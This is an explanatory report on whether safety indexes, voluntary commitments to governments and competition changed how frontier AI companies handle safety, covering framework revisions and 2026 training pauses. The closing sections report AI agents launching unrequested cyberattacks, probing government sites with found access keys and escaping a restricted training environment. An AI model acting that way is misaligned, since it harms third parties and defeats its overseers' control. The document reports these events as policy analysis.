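Small score differences can look important in these rankings. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth by gaining 0.22, since only 0.19 had separated fourth place from eighth in the winter. xAI's fall from fourth to seventh reflects a larger change of 0.52. Reviewers criticized xAI over large gaps in its safety testing and reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of minors. The latest edition also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, which may account for some of the movement.

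The lowest grades are for existential safety, which covers a company's plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. In the full table of grades, Anthropic and OpenAI have a D+, Google DeepMind has a D, and the other six companies have an F. In the previous edition, the top three all had a D. The report's summary says that no company exceeds a C-, which is true but could suggest that one of them got a C-.

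Mistral came last in its first appearance in the index. It had no published safety framework, did poorly on safety benchmarks, and didn't answer the survey. Releasing open-weight models doesn't explain most of its grade, because Alibaba also releases them and scored more than twice as high. Still, Mistral and other open-weight developers can object, with some merit, that the index favors companies that keep their models to themselves. One indicator is whether a company stops customers from retraining a model in ways that remove its safeguards, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

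### Which advice did companies take?

The institute also tells each company how to improve, so we can compare its December 2025 requests with what it found the following summer. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) urged Meta to complete the survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblower protection policy and did so by the summer.

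Companies didn't take the harder advice. The institute had asked DeepSeek and Alibaba to publish a safety framework and Z.ai to publish its framework in full, but none of them did. It had asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to define measurable thresholds for when a model is too dangerous, but reviewers complained in the summer that thresholds were still rarely quantitative. It had also asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws, but reviewers still considered both companies fairly hostile to regulation.

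We also can't be confident that the index caused the changes that did happen. Meta updated its safety framework as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and reviewers noticed that its attitude to risk changed after new leadership took over. Answering the survey also directly raises a company's grade, so part of the improvement in Meta's grade came from cooperating with the institute.

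Participation is useful in itself because the survey asks for information that companies haven't published. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called it "a win for transparency" when five companies answered in 2025. Five answered again in 2026, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out. The companies that didn't answer were the ones with the worst grades.

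### Two missing model cards

Critics can also single out one missing document, which is a simpler demand than a better grade.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. It described the release as experimental and said documentation would come later. After journalists drew attention to the omission, Google published a short card in mid-April and a fuller one around the end of the month. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that British lawmakers scrutinized the delay because Google had publicly promised to release such documents. In August, 60 of them signed an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI.

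The letter can't have caused Google to publish documents that were already public. Google's later disclosures are a better test of the letter's effect. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card the same day, along with a separate report on the tests required by its safety framework.

The case of xAI is similar. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card, and safety researchers at rival developers publicly criticized the company. About six weeks later, in August, xAI published a card with results on the model's dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and on its tendency to deceive. When xAI released Grok 4.1 in November, it published a card the same day.

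In both cases the company published the missing document within weeks and was on time with a later model. We would expect this if the criticism worked, and publishing a card costs very little compared with training a model. But both companies might have published eventually without the criticism, and other pressures were growing. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, starting in January 2026. By November, neither company had much to gain from continuing to publish late, since doing so would soon be illegal.

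The existence of a card is also weak evidence of its quality. In Summer 2026, a year after the Grok 4 dispute, one of the institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research.

### From disclosure to conduct

Scorecards have clearly reached the second step on the four-step scale given earlier, disclosure. There are a few signs of the third, changes to procedures or products. Wan and colleagues report that companies set up internal processes to answer the 2024 Transparency Index, though these were for disclosing information, not for making models safer. Future of Life Institute reviewers found that Meta had run more safety evaluations, and Meta now offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The index may have encouraged these changes, but so might the approaching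 legal deadlines.

Companies have hardly changed their practice on some of the more demanding procedures. The institute checks whether developers run controlled trials of how much a model helps people cause serious harm, for example by comparing people with and without access to it. No company had done this for the flagship model under review. Almost none had let genuinely independent experts review its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time. That disclosure is useful, but the early internal use remains largely unexamined.

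Neither index provides evidence of the fourth step, costly restraint. No developer appears to have delayed or given up a model because of a poor score. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the leading companies, including Anthropic, had instead weakened earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic had the institute's best overall grade in every edition whose overall grades appear here.

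## Did AI companies keep the safety promises they made to governments?

AI companies kept some of their safety promises to governments, most visibly the ones that only required them to publish something. Researchers found public evidence for about half of what 16 companies had promised the White House. Of the 20 companies that promised the British and South Korean governments a safety framework, 12 had published one by December 2025. It is much harder to tell whether either set of promises changed how companies build or release models.

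### What the White House asked for

On July 21, 2023, President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight promises, which Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023) reproduces in full:

1. Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers before release, which is known as red-teaming.
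2. Share information about risks with one another and with governments.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help people recognize AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish reports on what new models can do, their limits and their safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on social risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
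8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Nobody set a penalty for breaking a promise. But the administration was drafting an executive order and planned to seek legislation, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the promises a "bridge to government action". This was impure moral suasion, backed by a rather vague threat of government action.

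The promises were loosely worded. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any yet released, so a company that merely caught up with GPT-4 could argue that it didn't have to report anything. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to the company's own most powerful model. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, noticed a larger gap. The companies promised to test their models but didn't explain how the results would affect the decision to release them, so a company could find a serious danger and release the model anyway without breaking its promise to test.

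### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They used the original wording of the eight promises to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, 480 scores in all, as in the Transparency Index.

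The average score was about 52 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, ahead of Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple came last with 13 percent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, and the others had signed at least 15 months before it.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. They averaged 35 percent on red-teaming, arguably the most important promise for safety. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had tested for all the dangers the White House listed, which included biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

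Companies scored highest, 92 percent on average, on the promise to help people recognize AI-generated audio and images. But eight of the 16 companies got full marks because they made neither, and the other eight averaged 84 percent. Four of the 30 indicators concerned this promise, so a company that produced only text automatically scored at least 13 percent, which was Apple's total score. All 16 companies also earned a point for describing what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them.

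The two researchers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the decisions. Wang and colleagues partly blame vaguely worded commitments, such as "protecting children". They gave Meta the point for that commitment because it works with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. If researchers with written criteria disagree this often about whether a company has kept its word, the company can easily convince itself that it has.

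### Did signing change anything?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged about 45 percent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Committing early or joining the forum may have made companies more careful.

These comparisons are nearly the same, however, because all six forum members were among the seven original signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 percent, which is below the September average, so the early signatories' high average comes entirely from the forum members. Still, one company is weak evidence, particularly since Microsoft had hired away most of Inflection's staff in 2024.

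The study also has no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that refused to sign. The White House began with the leading developers, which had the most to test and the most staff to do it. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), published by the law firm that same week, noted that many AI companies were already red-teaming their models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better. Economists still dispute whether the EPA's 33/50 program reduced pollution, even though they could compare participants with thousands of companies that didn't join.

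### What public documents can't show

Like the Transparency Index's scores, these depend on disclosure, so they can be too low. The companies promised to publish reports on their models but not proof that they had kept the other promises, and a company with excellent security might not describe it, to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each published enough to earn two of the three points for security, so most of the others could probably have published something.

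The scores can also be too high, because on a yes-or-no indicator a company gets the same credit for a week of testing as for three months. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, but in 2024 a whistleblower told *The Washington Post* that the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. According to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, OpenAI had rushed its internal tests into one week.

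Rewards for reporting flaws raise a similar problem. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models, and that Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He thought such a program still arguably complied with the wording of the promise. A few months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks on it. The companies may have broadened their programs by then, or the researchers may have applied a more lenient standard.

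The promise to publish reports also had no deadline. Fortune (2025) called Google's delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card an apparent violation of its promises, and noted that OpenAI had released its Deep Research model weeks before the system card. Both companies eventually published, so whether they broke the promise depends on how late a report can be and still count.

Promises to give government testers access are easier to check, because the testers know whether they have received it. At a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a *Politico* report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

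### A promise with a deadline

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments obtained a more demanding promise from 16 companies. Nine had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, the United Arab Emirates' G42 and Technology Innovation Institute, and China's Zhipu.

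Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text. A company had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below the thresholds.

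Unlike the promises made to the White House, this one committed companies to costly restraint. But there was again no penalty for breaking it, and a company could change its approach as long as it publicly explained why.

Four more companies signed later. The UK government last added names to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on February 7, 2025, just before the deadline. Soon after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 companies had not done everything they promised, according to a press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). This may be less serious than it sounds, since a company could publish a framework on time and still fail by leaving out one required part.

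By December 2025, ten of the original 16 signatories and two of the four later ones had published frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists all 12. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung appear on neither list.

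Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise can't have caused those, but it could have caused the other nine. Among Chinese developers, at least, signing made no visible difference. 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu signed but published no framework, the same as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed.

Of the 12 frameworks, METR found that nine included thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine included conditions for stopping a release, and eight included conditions for stopping development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's had none. Under the Seoul text, companies could define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk, so a framework without capability thresholds doesn't necessarily break the promise. Leaving out the conditions for stopping is harder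 to excuse.

### How xAI met its deadline

On February 10, 2025, as the Paris summit opened, Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft framework. xAI (2025) expected it to apply only to "future models not currently in development" and planned to release an updated version within three months. The company published the draft on time, but made no commitments about the models it was selling or building.

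xAI had not published a new version when the three months ended in May. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged xAI to bring the draft up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks. xAI released Grok 4 that month with only the draft in place. It published the final framework on August 20, about three months late. The table compares the final framework with the draft.

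| Subject | Draft, February 2025 | Final version, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models only | xAI's models, including current ones |
| Biology and chemistry | Example limits on four tests, such as 65% on one of hazardous biological knowledge | Must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions |
| Cyberattacks | Example limits on two tests, such as 30% on a set of hacking challenges | No limit |
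| Lying under pressure | Example limit of 50% | Must lie less than 50% of the time |
| Seeking power or resisting correction | Example limits on four measures | No limit |
| If a catastrophe is imminent | xAI "would" notify the police and shut the system down | xAI "may" do so |

The final version was better in some ways. It covered models that people were already using, and it made the limits on restricted questions and lying conditions for release rather than examples. It also identified five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon at which filters would block the model from helping (xAI, 2025). Stelling and colleagues considered this the best description of such a threat in any of the 12 frameworks.

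The other changes mostly weakened the framework. Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's example limits on hacking, according to Stelling and colleagues, and the final version had no such limits. This may be less bad than it looks, because the draft's limits were ambiguous. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that they might have applied to a model's raw abilities or only to what it would do with its safeguards on.

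AI Lab Watch also criticizes the limit on lying, which was xAI's only release condition for loss of control. The test compares a model's answer to a plain question with its answer when it has been told, for example, to promote a zoo. A model could do well on this test while hiding its own aims, which is the more serious worry. Even if the test were good, a 50 percent limit would allow a model to lie almost half the time.

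The deadline may still have been useful. It gave critics a date to point to, and xAI eventually published a framework that applied to its current models. But counting published frameworks gives equal weight to xAI's draft, its final version and Anthropic's much more detailed policy.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, examined what the 12 frameworks commit companies to do. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. They then averaged the scores, giving more weight to the criteria they considered more important.

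The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent and G42 with 24 percent, while Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The table shows the median for each area and the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best practice among the 12 on every criterion.

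| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Airlines and nuclear plants have learned from decades of accidents, and Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as aspirational. The 54 percent figure is more informative because it includes only commitments that at least one AI company has already made. The gap is widest in governance, where a company could copy most of the best practices without new research. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits, and only Anthropic gave any detail about a senior executive responsible for risk.

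The frameworks were also weak on the central promise from Seoul. No company scored above 50 percent for having a clear policy to stop development when its safeguards are inadequate. All 12 scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. That makes it hard to tell whether a company has exceeded its own limits.

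Like the White House scores, these depend on what companies write down. Amazon scored highest on security measures partly because it described them over nearly three pages. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind overall, though AI Lab Watch's broader assessment gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. A company could also score well by describing a careful process it doesn't follow.

### New standard or old habits?

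Skeptics can argue that governments mostly got companies to promise what they were already doing, and this seems largely right about the White House commitments. Red-teaming was already common, and companies had commercial reasons to protect their weights and describe their models. Four of the signatories launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House announcement, so they had presumably been planning it for some time.

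The Seoul promise is more likely to have changed what companies did. Companies promised to publish a safety framework by a set date, and most of the published frameworks came out after they made the promise. Some of those companies might have written one anyway, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had. But it seems unlikely that so many would have done so within about a year without being asked.

The promises may also have helped by giving lawmakers something to build on. The White House text called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulations covered the same issues. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and fines them up to $1 million for violating it, while the European Union's code of practice asks for similar documents. xAI had been three months late with its voluntary framework, but it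 now has a legal duty to have one, and in December 2025 it stated that its latest framework complied with the California law (xAI, 2025).

This doesn't prove that the laws depended on the promises, because lawmakers could have copied Anthropic's 2023 policy without any summit. Ee and O'Brien worried in 2023 that the White House commitments might block regulation instead of leading to it. California and Europe have since regulated, but the federal government has gone back to asking for voluntary cooperation. Biden's executive order was rescinded, and in August 2026 the White House announced it had finished a new voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials wouldn't say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies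 report publicly on how they keep their promises, but outsiders can't check such reports without knowing what the framework says.

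## Does competition weaken voluntary restraint?

Competition weakens voluntary restraint when one company bears the cost and most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. It tends to encourage responsible conduct when buyers can see that conduct and will pay for it. Most of the costly things outsiders ask of frontier developers are of the first kind. Rivals copied much of Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, but some of them reserved the right to relax their safeguards if others went ahead without any, and in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause even if its rivals didn't. Even so, competition hasn't ruled out restraint. OpenAI halted training twice in 2026, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

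### When do rivals make a company behave better?

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Andrei Shleifer (2004) argued that people often blame greed for conduct that competition explains better. For example, if a factory hires children at low wages and cuts its prices, its rivals lose sales unless they do the same, even if their owners dislike the practice. Competition also reduces profits, which leaves owners less money to spend on ethical conduct. Shleifer was more hopeful about the long run, because competition makes societies wealthier, and wealthier people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct.

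Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found a similar problem in vehicle inspections in New York State. A driver whose car pollutes too much wants the garage to pass it anyway, while everyone else wants cleaner air. Across 28 million emissions tests, garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

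*Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* (Björn Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao, 2015) reports a more encouraging result from a laboratory market. Sellers could offer a cheap product that cost a bystander money or a more expensive one that reduced the harm. Many buyers paid extra for the less harmful product, and it generally remained on the market when the researchers increased competition among sellers. Buyers did show less concern for the bystander than people who faced a comparable choice outside a market. Trading may therefore have reduced people's concern a little, but more competition among sellers did not obviously reduce it further.

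Two studies of real companies found that competition increased CSR. *When Necessity Becomes a Virtue* (Fernández-Kranz and Santaló, 2010) found that American companies in more competitive industries had better social ratings and polluted less. Because industries might differ in many other ways, *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Flammer, 2015) looked at large cuts in American import tariffs between 1992 and 2005, which exposed some manufacturers to new foreign rivals but not others. The exposed companies increased their CSR relative to the rest, which Flammer interprets as an attempt to stand out from cheaper imports.

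These findings are easier to reconcile if we ask what the customer gets. Suppose that a company adds a safeguard that costs c per customer, and raises its price to match. If customers value the safeguard at v, the share of customers that the company gains is roughly

s(v − c)

where s is the share who switch for each dollar of difference between companies. More rivals usually mean a larger s, because customers have more places to go. The table uses invented figures for a monthly chatbot subscription.

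| Safeguard | v | c | Few rivals (s = 1% per dollar) | Many rivals (s = 10% per dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the customer's own files private | $3.00 | $2.00 | Gains 1% | Gains 10% |
| Stops other people from using the model to make weapons | $0.20 | $2.00 | Loses 1.8% | Loses 18% |

More competition increases the reward for protecting privacy and the penalty for preventing weapons. The manufacturers in Flammer's study could win customers by being responsible, as could software vendors that fixed security flaws quickly, but a strict garage could only lose customers. Fernández-Kranz and Santaló also found that social ratings varied more among companies in competitive industries, as we would expect if some companies sought the buyers who cared and left the others to rivals.

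A pause in training is more extreme than the case in the second row. It protects everyone about equally, including people who use a rival's chatbot, so customers have almost no selfish reason to choose the company that pauses. But none of these studies covers a company that withheld its main product, and applying findings about emissions tests to frontier AI is an inference.

### What rivals copied from Anthropic

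Anthropic tried to use competition to promote safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework from a frontier developer. Anthropic promised that if the required safeguards weren't ready in time, it would pause training more powerful models until they were.

Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other companies would adopt similar policies and governments might eventually make them law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes how he thinks this works. When a candidate accepts a job because of a responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This fits the pattern in the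 economic studies, except that the people who notice and value the conduct are recruits instead of customers.

Rivals did adopt similar policies, OpenAI within about three months and Google DeepMind within about eight. Anthropic says that some companies also built filters similar to its own against biological weapons, and that the principles behind the frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

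Anthropic probably deserves only part of the credit. METR had proposed this kind of policy and was promoting it to the whole industry in 2023. The British government also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit that November. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have heard these requests even if Anthropic had not acted first. Still, a working example from a competitor must have made it harder to argue that the idea was impractical.

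Rivals adopted the tests, the capability thresholds and the format of the document much more readily than a firm promise to stop, as SaferAI's low scores for that part of the frameworks suggest.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, accepts that the recruiting mechanism exists but doubts that it does more good than harm. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic has to compete for the lead to set an example, and that doing so draws other companies into a faster race as well as a safer one. Amodei admits this tension, and he also admits that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. If a company can influence others without leading, Anthropic's influence on safety is a weaker reason for it to build the most powerful models than it first seems. Mowshowitz also has a smaller worry that candidates may praise a practice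 mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead its rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

### Promises that depend on competitors

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals proceed without them. Anthropic's 2023 policy limited this to an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the much broader October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

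OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. It could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable protection, provided that it announced the change, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and remained more protective than the rival. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Meta, in a framework published the same month, reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model might not be given that level if a competitor's model could already do as much harm.

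The reasoning behind these clauses is fairly strong for misuse. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one willing model, and if a rival already sells one, a second adds little danger. The reasoning is much weaker for accidents. Suppose that each of two developers has an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a model, with disastrous results. The chance that at least one of them does is

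1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent

so the second developer nearly doubles the danger by going ahead. A rival's carelessness doesn't make one's own model any easier to control.

The clauses also make careful companies' standards depend on those of the least careful one. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far its standards can fall, but it could keep that promise by being only slightly more careful than a reckless company. Each developer judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, often with little information about what the rival does internally.

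A company that expects to give way under competition helps outsiders by admitting it in advance in a competitor clause. The conditional promise might also encourage rivals to be careful, if they want to avoid a general relaxation. But a campaigner who obtains a framework with such a clause has only a promise about what the company will do if its rivals cooperate, which is when restraint is easiest.

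### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026, and explained the revision in unusual detail. It considered several parts of the old policy a success. Its staff had built better filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons because they had to comply with the policy. In May 2025, the company had also switched on the stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, at what it describes as a reasonable cost.

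Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but passing them didn't prove that the models were dangerous. Anthropic supported a lengthy laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

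The US government had also moved slowly and was prioritizing growth and competitiveness. Finally, Anthropic thought that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards its old policy set out for more powerful models. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

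The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress, though it describes these as public targets, not hard commitments. Every three to six months it issues a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review the report under certain conditions, but none of Anthropic's models met those conditions in February.

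Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic gave, but the others depend on it more than they seem to. The original policy already required Anthropic to stop if it couldn't provide a safeguard. Being unable to provide one is a reason to abandon that promise only if stopping is unacceptable, and it was unacceptable mainly because others would carry on. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that week that he did not think it made sense for the company to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead. *Time* reported that Anthropic now promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

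This is what the economic argument predicts, but the timing makes it hard to rule out that Anthropic simply didn't want to stop. It kept its promise while the safeguards were affordable and withdrew it before reaching the levels at which they might not be. Chris Painter of METR told *Time* he was also concerned that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that forces anyone to react.

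Anthropic's best defense is that it could have kept the promise in name only. It had never fully defined the safeguards for its higher levels, so it could have chosen easy ones and declared that it had complied. Withdrawing a promise openly is better than that, but how well this defense holds up depends on how open Anthropic was about the withdrawal.

### How often do frameworks get weaker?

Several companies have been removing commitments from their safety frameworks, and their announcements often leave out the details. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu counted a change as material only if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how firmly the company bound itself, what it would disclose, or what would happen as a result.

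Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document. For instance, one of Google DeepMind's thresholds had applied to models that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. The revised threshold referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

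Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each change. Some accounts did identify the change and its direction. Others mentioned only the general type of commitment, such as safeguards, and left the reader to find out what had happened to it. Zhu calls such a change partially announced, and calls a change silent if the account didn't mention it even in general terms. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number silent, the two measures are

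strict rate = (S + P) / M = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64 percent

lenient rate = S / M = 118 / 392 = 30 percent

On the strict measure, companies failed to identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one. These rates cover eight revisions, because xAI published no account of its other four. The rate was higher for weakening changes in seven of the eight.

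Anthropic's version 3.0 contained more material changes than any other revision in the study. It weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. Anthropic was open about withdrawing its promise to pause and explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but Zhu found that its account didn't clearly identify 58 of the 86 changes, and didn't mention 27 of them at all. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one.

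The 75 percent figure can easily mislead because it leaves out the 173 new commitments that companies added across the 12 revisions. If we count every addition as an improvement, weakenings make up slightly less than half of all material changes. That is probably too generous, since a new promise to publish a report doesn't make up for a lost promise to stop.

The coding also has a serious weakness. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first pass, and other runs and versions of Claude did all the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases but had also written the coding rules, and no other person coded the documents independently. The models' codes matched closely on which changes were material and which way they went, but much less on whether a company had announced a change. On that question, two of the Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's final codes, where 1 is perfect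 agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion. Most of these disagreements were between "announced" and "partially announced", so the lenient rate of 30 percent is more reliable than the strict rate.

The strict rate also depends on how the changes are counted, and it fell from 64 to 49 percent when Zhu grouped them by section of the document. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so we can't say whether AI companies are unusually bad at explaining their revisions. Zhu stresses that companies were not necessarily hiding the changes they left unannounced, because the people who write announcements may be keener to describe additions.

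The study also doesn't show that competition caused the weakening. A company might loosen a commitment because a rival had done so, or because it had learned from experience that the original was badly designed. Nobody can separate these explanations statistically with only seven companies, all of which could read one another's frameworks. Anthropic's revision is the best evidence that competition contributed, because the company itself explained the role its rivals played.

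### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training before Anthropic did. In July 2026 it halted development after a swarm of its AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* listed that incident as background to the company's slower pace, along with early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the highest threshold for cyberattacks in its safety framework. OpenAI's new safety monitoring increased computing use by about 20 percent, according to Constantin's *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time.

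OpenAI halted training of its latest models again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company made the decision hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. In one, agents had found keys for accessing government data but gathered only public information. OpenAI later wrote that it had paused after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, and that it had done so "at a real competitive cost".

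These pauses are better evidence of restraint that requires sacrifice than any published framework, because OpenAI stopped work on models it wanted to build while its rivals continued. But the pauses also protected OpenAI, because a developer whose agents attack other companies or government websites risks lawsuits and new laws, and it can't sell agents that customers are afraid to use. The chemical companies in Responsible Care likewise did better on accidents than on routine pollution.

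Then, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. He denied that a safety or security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

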